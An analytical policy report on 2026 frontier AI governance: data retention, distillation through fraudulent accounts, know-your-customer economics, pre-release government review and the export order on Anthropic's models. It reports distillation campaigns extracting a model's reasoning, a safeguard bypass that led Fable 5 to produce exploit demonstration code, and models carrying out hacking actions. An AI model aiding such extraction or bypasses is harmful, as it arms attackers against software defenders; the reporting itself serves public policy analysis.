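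Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This makes some attacks hard to spot. An OpenAI policy official gave the example of two conversations that could each be innocent: in one, a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one, the same user asks about remote access and what security tools can detect.

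In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos with stronger blocks, and began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, allowed no opt-outs, and also applied on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

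On August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to look for patterns of misuse across conversations without showing the company the underlying text. Anthropic then developed its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that customers can store conversation records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the records and sends any warnings to the customer, so its staff don't need to read anything.

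CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a reversal less than three months after the launch. The word "Drops" slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic let eligible customers keep zero retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which listed Fable 5.2 in November, still gives 30 days as that model's default retention period.

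No public data show how much revenue the original rule cost. The episode does suggest that a safety rule is hard for one developer to keep when large customers dislike it and a rival promises not to impose it. The compromise is also weak because warnings that go only to the customer are of little use if the customer is planning the attack.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Distillers, who train their own models on another model's answers, are harder for identity checks to stop than lone hackers because they are organised and well funded, and they need many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so many might have looked unremarkable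 on their own.

Later campaigns were larger and used fewer accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through about 3,500 accounts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). If those accounts made all the exchanges, each averaged about 43,000. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed back the answers. Because these requests came from real users, the traffic was presumably harder to recognise.

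US agencies agree that the practice is widespread. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese developers, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

A compulsory identity check would make each account more expensive, because the distiller would need an identity document and a person whose face matches it. Finding 24,000 such people would be a serious obstacle, but finding 3,500 would be much less of one for a company of Alibaba's size, which could pay people to open accounts and hand them over. Distillers can also get conversations without opening accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they have bought logs of conversations that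 other people held through legitimate accounts.

Anthropic had more success by watching how accounts behaved. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that new defences reduced copying by 90% to 99%. The main one is a classifier, a program that detects attempts to extract the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours, and restricted what new accounts could do. It put the rate of wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. But the company had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences, so the reduction may not last.

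The company said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. As a rough guide to the scale, ten trillion tokens would cost between $80 million and $400 million at the current price of Mythos. Even the higher figure is about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

### The proposed rule for cloud providers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American companies that rent out computing capacity to identify foreign customers, and anyone who owns at least 25% of a foreign customer, before opening an account. Providers would collect information including names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and the IP addresses used for access, and keep it for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. They would also need procedures for helping customers whose identity they could not confirm.

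The proposed cloud rule would exempt US persons, but providers would have to check every customer to identify them. The rule defines a "US person" to include anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese student in Boston would be a US person under the rule but, in most cases, a foreign national under export law. A provider could therefore comply fully with the cloud rule without knowing its users' citizenship.

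The rule would also have little effect on chatbot accounts, because it covers services on which customers can run software they choose. It targets foreigners who rent American computers to carry out cyberattacks or train large models.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A proposed rule is not legally binding. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis because the government rescinded the October 2023 executive order it drew on.

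### When verification pays

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month, $95 million from honest customers and $5 million from rule-breakers. The numbers in this example are assumed, though the 5% share from rule-breakers is at the bottom of Anthropic's range of 5% to 7%.

The developer decides to verify everyone. Some honest customers leave because they find this intrusive or can't provide the required documents, which cuts revenue from honest customers by 4%, or $3.8 million. The checks also stop 80% of the abuse, which costs the developer another $4 million in sales. But the developer can now offer verified customers capabilities that it used to block. Customers who together spend $20 million a month move to a new tier priced 50% higher and buy as much as before, which adds $10 million, for a net revenue gain of $2.2 million.

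In general, the change in revenue is

$$\Delta R = pU - hH - bA$$

where *U* is the spending that moves to the new tier and *p* is the price premium. *H* is honest revenue and *h* the share of it that leaves, while *A* is abusive revenue and *b* the share that the checks block. With the numbers above, the premium has to exceed 39% before revenue rises.

| Assumed policy | Honest sales lost ($m) | Abusive sales lost ($m) | Gain from the new tier ($m) | Change in monthly revenue ($m) |
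|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify everyone, 50% premium | 3.8 | 4.0 | 10.0 | +2.2 |
| Verify everyone, 30% premium | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −1.8 |
| Verify everyone, 50% premium, twice as many honest sales lost | 7.6 | 4.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Verify only applicants for the new tier, 50% premium | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | +10.0 |

The last row is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Its appeal is that people who don't want the extra abilities can skip the check, and rejected applicants can remain ordinary customers. The drawback is that distillers can keep using the ordinary models.

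A developer short of computing capacity would do better than the table shows, because it could resell the capacity that departing customers had used. Blocking abuse may also protect later sales by slowing down a copycat, a benefit that doesn't appear in a single month's revenue.

The premium is the most doubtful assumption. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two-thirds below the original prices for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 is also the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so a vetted customer gets fewer refusals rather than a different model. The extra revenue may have to come from greater use. In the example, the customers moving to the new tier would bring in the same $10 million if they bought 50% more at the old price, but serving them would take more computing.

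### The argument over KYC

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad know-your-customer rules for AI. It accepts them where a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its strongest systems, a description that fits Project Glasswing, but objects to a general duty to identify and monitor customers who do security work.

Cato doubts that such a duty would catch the right people. It gives the example of two users who enter the same request to map a network, one to test the defences of a rural hospital system and the other to help a ransomware gang. The developer could tell them apart only with information about the users, and the criminal would lie if asked for it.

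OpenAI also recognizes that a request doesn't reveal its purpose, but unlike Cato, it concludes that access to riskier abilities should depend on evidence about the person, gathered by objective criteria. This is persuasive if the alternative is to refuse both the hospital's tester and the criminal, because the tester can then get access by passing the check. If both could previously use the model without any check, Cato has the stronger case, since the check adds paperwork for the tester while the criminal can try another provider or an open-weight model. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these situations one assumes.

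Cato's main evidence that KYC costs more than it achieves comes from banking. It cites a year in which bank reporting rules cost $59 billion to follow and generated 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about 100,000 reports per investigation. The comparison leaves out investigations by other agencies and any crimes the rules deterred. It is still a good warning about what happens when companies are penalized for missing a suspicious customer but not for reporting an innocent one. A law might create that incentive for AI developers, though today's voluntary schemes don't.

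The privacy objection is that records of customers' security work would show attackers which companies have which weaknesses. Storing the records with each customer, as Anthropic now proposes, would at least avoid putting them all in one place. Only businesses have that option, and individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme still have to let the company keep their data.

Cato also fears for free inquiry. Researchers and journalists ask models how attacks work, and some may stop asking if they know the government could read the log. The concern isn't limited to vetted users, because Fable's 30-day retention applies by default to people who never sought special access. Developers can reply that their general models still answer many security questions without an identity check. Nobody seems to have measured how many questions people avoid asking for this reason.

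Cato predicts that founders will avoid security products to escape the scrutiny. The schemes are more open than that suggests, since independent researchers can join and OpenAI is subsidising poorer organisations. Small security companies do have some cause for complaint, because they need separate approval for each service they offer to clients. Anthropic also doesn't yet allow them to use the programme for products in which customers can prompt the model, though its own scanning product, Claude Security, already runs on Mythos 5.2.

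Cato would first try heavier penalties for hacking, more money for enforcement and better security practice. Better security would help against any attacker. Penalties are less promising against the foreign groups that worry the government most, and Cato concedes that American subpoenas have little effect in some countries.

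## Government review before a model is released

A government review can delay a model's release, and until then the developer earns little from a model it has already paid to train. The US review is officially voluntary. In the best-documented case so far, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went on general sale 13 days late. A large developer can afford a delay that short, but the government keeps most of the rules secret, so developers and their investors can't easily predict how long the next delay will be.

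### The text of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA led the work. Under the text that the White House issued, a developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. The developer asks whether its model, which may still be in development, is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
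2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so that they can defend critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe them as the wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everybody else, so a developer could give the government its full 30 days and still be weeks away from selling to the public.

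The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross it. Letting them ask during development helps somewhat, but they sign compute contracts long before they have a model to ask about. When they sign, they can't know whether a review will delay the income meant to pay for those contracts.

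The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it does not ban licensing. Agencies keep all their other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to find another law to sue under.

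An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order was otherwise practically the same.

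The shorter limit is still worth a lot to a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, because a 90-day review would last half that long.

### Testing agreements and the August framework

The government was testing unreleased models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. CAISI tests for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking, so its tests are broader than the order's benchmark.

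CAISI's position is rather insecure. No statute makes it permanent, and one director lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause left customers and investors without an outside assessment of what new models can do.

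The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the document and will share the details only with companies that take part. Outsiders therefore depend on what unnamed people have told reporters.

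Those people told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

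Government review of a model that is ready to launch could be expensive for its developer. A developer can finish other work while officials test an early version, but it has little left to do on a launch-ready model, so more of the review becomes pure delay. The limits on staff could also slow down the next model, because developers increasingly use their own unreleased models for coding and research. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the limits seem to restrict this internal use.

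The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Restrictions after release would achieve little because nobody can recall published weights, which is a good reason to test an open-weight model before publication. Officials told companies that they might add open models, according to the Daily Signal. For now, open-weight developers avoid the wait for review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

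Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. He seems right, because publishing the benchmark could help a developer tune a model to score below the threshold, while publishing a timetable would not. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the secrecy may also keep companies out of the programme, because those the White House didn't brief may know too little to volunteer.

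The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found still no public criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the benchmark and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The federation considers the extra time needed for outside assessment manageable. Developers might well accept a slightly longer review if they knew what to expect from it.

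### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time it had made such a request of an American developer before a model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been previewing the model's three versions with officials for about a month. These were Sol (the most capable), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

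The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners while the administration built its framework. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

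OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to its new model on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. The limits applied to all three versions, so OpenAI also had to hold back Luna, its everyday model, which costs a fifth as much as Sol, its strongest.

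OpenAI agreed to the government's approval process but objected to it publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that the process should not become "the long-term default" and complained that it kept the best tools from users, developers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

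The complaint about defenders is serious because a delay meant to protect software also delays repairs to it. It is hard to say how much protection the delay provided. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and it admitted that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model.

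CAISI carried out more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. The general release came on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. Altman had said that OpenAI was planning an open launch on June 26, so the delay was roughly 13 days. OpenAI used the preview to have outside testers keep looking for weaknesses.

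A review tied to the launch date misses dangers from models still in internal testing. Hugging Face calculated that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, and July 13. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was partly responsible. Delaying the sale of GPT-5.6 could not have stopped that model, because OpenAI was still testing it internally.

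### What a delay costs

A simple estimate of the cost of a delay is

$$C = rD + L$$

where *r* is the daily revenue that the new model would add, *D* is the number of days of delay, and *L* is the revenue lost from customers who go to rivals. The word "add" is important, because many customers keep paying for the older model while they wait.

Suppose that *r* is $10 million, which is not an estimate for GPT-5.6. For comparison, Anthropic's newest models earned about $150 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the example treats about a fifteenth of such revenue as truly new.

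Suppose also that *L* is $0.2 million times the square of the delay in days, so doubling the delay quadruples this part of the cost. Few customers leave over a short wait, but the losses grow faster as the wait goes on and rivals release new models.

| Length of delay | New revenue missed ($m) | Lost to rivals ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 130 | 34 | 164 |
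| 30 days, the order's limit on government access | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| 43 days, if a 13-day partner preview follows | 430 | 370 | 800 |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 900 | 1,620 | 2,520 |

For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, the 13-day delay would cost about 1% of a quarter's revenue and the 90-day delay about 15%. The 15% figure is the least reliable because it depends heavily on how quickly customers leave, and departures would stop once everyone inclined to leave had gone.

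The formula leaves out what partners pay to use the model during a preview and what the developer saves on serving customers when it sells less, both of which reduce the loss. Some of the revenue may also be delayed rather than lost if the model's successor slips by the same amount. The loss could be larger if the developer has reserved computing capacity for a launch that doesn't happen.

An uncertain delay can cost more than a known one of the same average length. In the example, a delay that everyone knows will last 15 days costs $195 million. Now suppose there is an even chance of no delay or a 30-day delay. The average is still 15 days, but the expected cost is half of $480 million, or $240 million. The long delay does so much extra damage that the chance of no delay doesn't make up for it. In general, if *L* is *k* times the square of the delay, the expected cost is

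$$E[C] = rE[D] + k\left(E[D]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(D)\right)$$

The last term is the loss from uncertainty, which grows as the delay varies more. If customers left at a constant rate instead, only the average delay would matter.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to use the waiting time well. A developer that knows it has 30 days can use its spare chips for training and give customers a release date. If approval could come any day, it has to keep capacity ready. If it sets aside $5 million of computing a day for the launch, leaving that idle for 13 days would waste another $65 million, much of which it could have saved with a firm date.

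*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the law firm Skadden (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. That is sensible, but the 30 days cover only the part of the wait that has a limit. A business choosing a model may be more willing to wait for a fixed date than for a launch "in the coming weeks", which was all OpenAI could promise in June.

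### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It says the government's measures together amount to a licensing system, although no single measure created one. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access, and decides when the public can have the model. The export-control order against Anthropic served as the threat, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6.

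The administration denies that developers need its permission to release a model. When the press reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases, and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

The administration has the better legal argument that its review was not a licensing system. Such a system normally forbids people to do something without permission, and no law forbade OpenAI to sell GPT-5.6 on June 26. But OpenAI could reasonably expect that refusing to cooperate would harm it, even if nobody threatened it. Officials were approving customers one at a time, and the commerce secretary wanted the whole government satisfied first. His department had just forced two of a rival's models off the market.

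The centre's explanation of why OpenAI cooperated is weaker. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. The centre also describes the administration as punishing companies for refusing its requests, but officials justified the Anthropic order on national security grounds, and the centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

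"Licensing" fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 launch worked. The case that a permanent system exists is weaker, because it depends mostly on two interventions in June, before the framework was finished.

An informal system could be worse for a developer than a formal licensing system. A well-designed licensing law would have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and a licensed company would have some assurance that it could keep selling. Critics with quite different politics have made similar complaints. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the current arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

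The secrecy would also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened. If it did, investors in the delayed company would have no published criteria to check the decision against.

The review could become compulsory in practice without further government pressure. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins them. For example, a bank choosing between two models might ask which one the government had tested. A developer that stayed out of the review would then lose customers.

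### Who could block a release under the proposed laws

Congress could replace the informal practice with a statute, but the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts. The bills differ most on who should be in charge. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would take the leading role away from the NSA and create a civilian-led system. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The House bill of November 10 would instead make the federal review mandatory, though a law could require a developer to submit a model and still let the company decide whether to release it.

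Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text in October, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. The Center describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues.

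| Arrangement | Who may block a release | Evidence needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 as written | Nobody | None, since the benchmark decides only whether a model is covered | None under the order |
| Practice with GPT-5.6 | Formally only OpenAI, which acted at the White House's request | Officials' judgement that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities | No published procedure |
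| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, if a court agrees | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court has to agree before the block |
| Center for American Progress' proposal | The executive branch, temporarily | Clear requirements set by Congress | Judicial review, and possibly a vote of Congress |

Anthropic's draft would give developers the most protection, because officials would have to prove their case before they could stop a sale. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for a review before release, because officials would have to show that a catastrophe was close when hardly anyone outside the company had used the model. They might have good reason to worry about a model and still be unable to meet that standard.

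The centre's proposal would let officials act sooner, but a developer could lose weeks of sales before a judge heard its case. Even if the developer won, customers who had left might not return. A short, fixed limit on temporary restrictions would reduce that risk and give the developer a latest possible end date to plan around.

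## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the version for the general public, did not return until July 1. The order relied on export law, which mostly deals with things that cross a border, and no court has decided whether that law covers people who type questions into a model on an American server. Anthropic probably lost little revenue directly, but to end the restrictions it agreed to work with the government on the release of future models too.

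### How export law applies to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations. A company has to work out whether it plans to export a controlled item. If so, it may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

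"Item" and "export" have broad meanings in export-control law. A controlled item can be information, such as instructions for building a machine. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague is exporting it to Canada, unless the colleague is a U.S. permanent resident.

BIS normally sets controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also inform a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS doesn't publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A public rule often follows.

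Export-control law fits a frontier model's weights better than its other parts, because someone could copy the weights and take them abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added weights to the control list but exempted open-weight models from the licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce was not applying any general control on weights when Anthropic released Fable 5. Even if enforced, the rule would hardly have affected ordinary customers, because they use a model without receiving its weights.

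### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9, though Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many requests about computer security, including some that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

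The US government had tested the safeguards too. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic had done roughly what the June 2 executive order asked of developers, but this protected the company for less than a week.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Dario Amodei then had a series of tense calls with officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but he didn't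 persuade them.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models that evening and kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best remaining model.

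The models came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempted selected US organisations | No customers | About 100 organisations |
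| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the controls | The general public, from the next day | The selected organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

The June 26 exemption covered organisations named in an annex to Lutnick's letter, along with their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of exempted organisations at about 100.

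Lutnick set out the final terms in his letter of June 30, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes from Reuters. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do the following:

- Proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models.
- Work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models".
- Inform the government of any malicious activity.

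### Conflicting accounts of the bypass

Everyone agrees that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards and that the model then identified some software flaws, but opinions differ on how dangerous this was.

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

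Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, that it had seen only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Its June 30 account adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This sounds more serious, but Anthropic had by then repeated the work on other models, and it names eight that could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5.

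Amazon's view is known mostly from secondhand accounts. It did not respond to S&P Global's July request for comment. Its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason to avoid a needless scandal, which makes the warning more credible, but reporting a flaw is not the same as asking for a worldwide ban. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

The security executives sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised a letter to Lutnick and Cairncross that had more than 80 signatures on June 14 and nearly 150 two days later. In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos and colleagues (2026) accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. But they argued that other models had the same capabilities Amazon had found, and that any model meant to write secure code has to recognise insecure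 code. They wrote that removing the models took the best tools away from defenders, and asked that any future rules rest on scientific evaluation and give companies reasonable time to fix problems.

One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. She said they involved prompts designed for defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She appears to be the outside expert Anthropic brought in to assess the findings, so she wasn't wholly independent.

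Anthropic has the better evidence on what this bypass did. It named the models it tested, so others could check the claim, while the government has published no assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its results, so outsiders can't tell what it advised before the order.

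Officials may have worried more about future bypasses than about this one. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would expose much more than a similar failure in Haiku. This fear is reasonable but applies to every powerful model with safeguards of this kind. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could be made completely resistant to such bypasses, and it warned that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

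A shared scale for rating the severity of bypasses would help. Anthropic proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same things.

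Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem remains unresolved, since Anthropic did not address it in either statement. The government also has not explained why it restricted only one developer. On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members asked whether rivals should expect similar treatment, according to Duncan (2026) in The Washington Post. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order, but Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act.

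### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

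Mayer Brown found some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation names particular countries, and Lutnick restricted foreigners from every country, so a Canadian lawyer in Toronto needed a licence just as a Russian officer in Moscow did. Commerce could argue that a customer in a friendly country might pass on the model's answers, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything.

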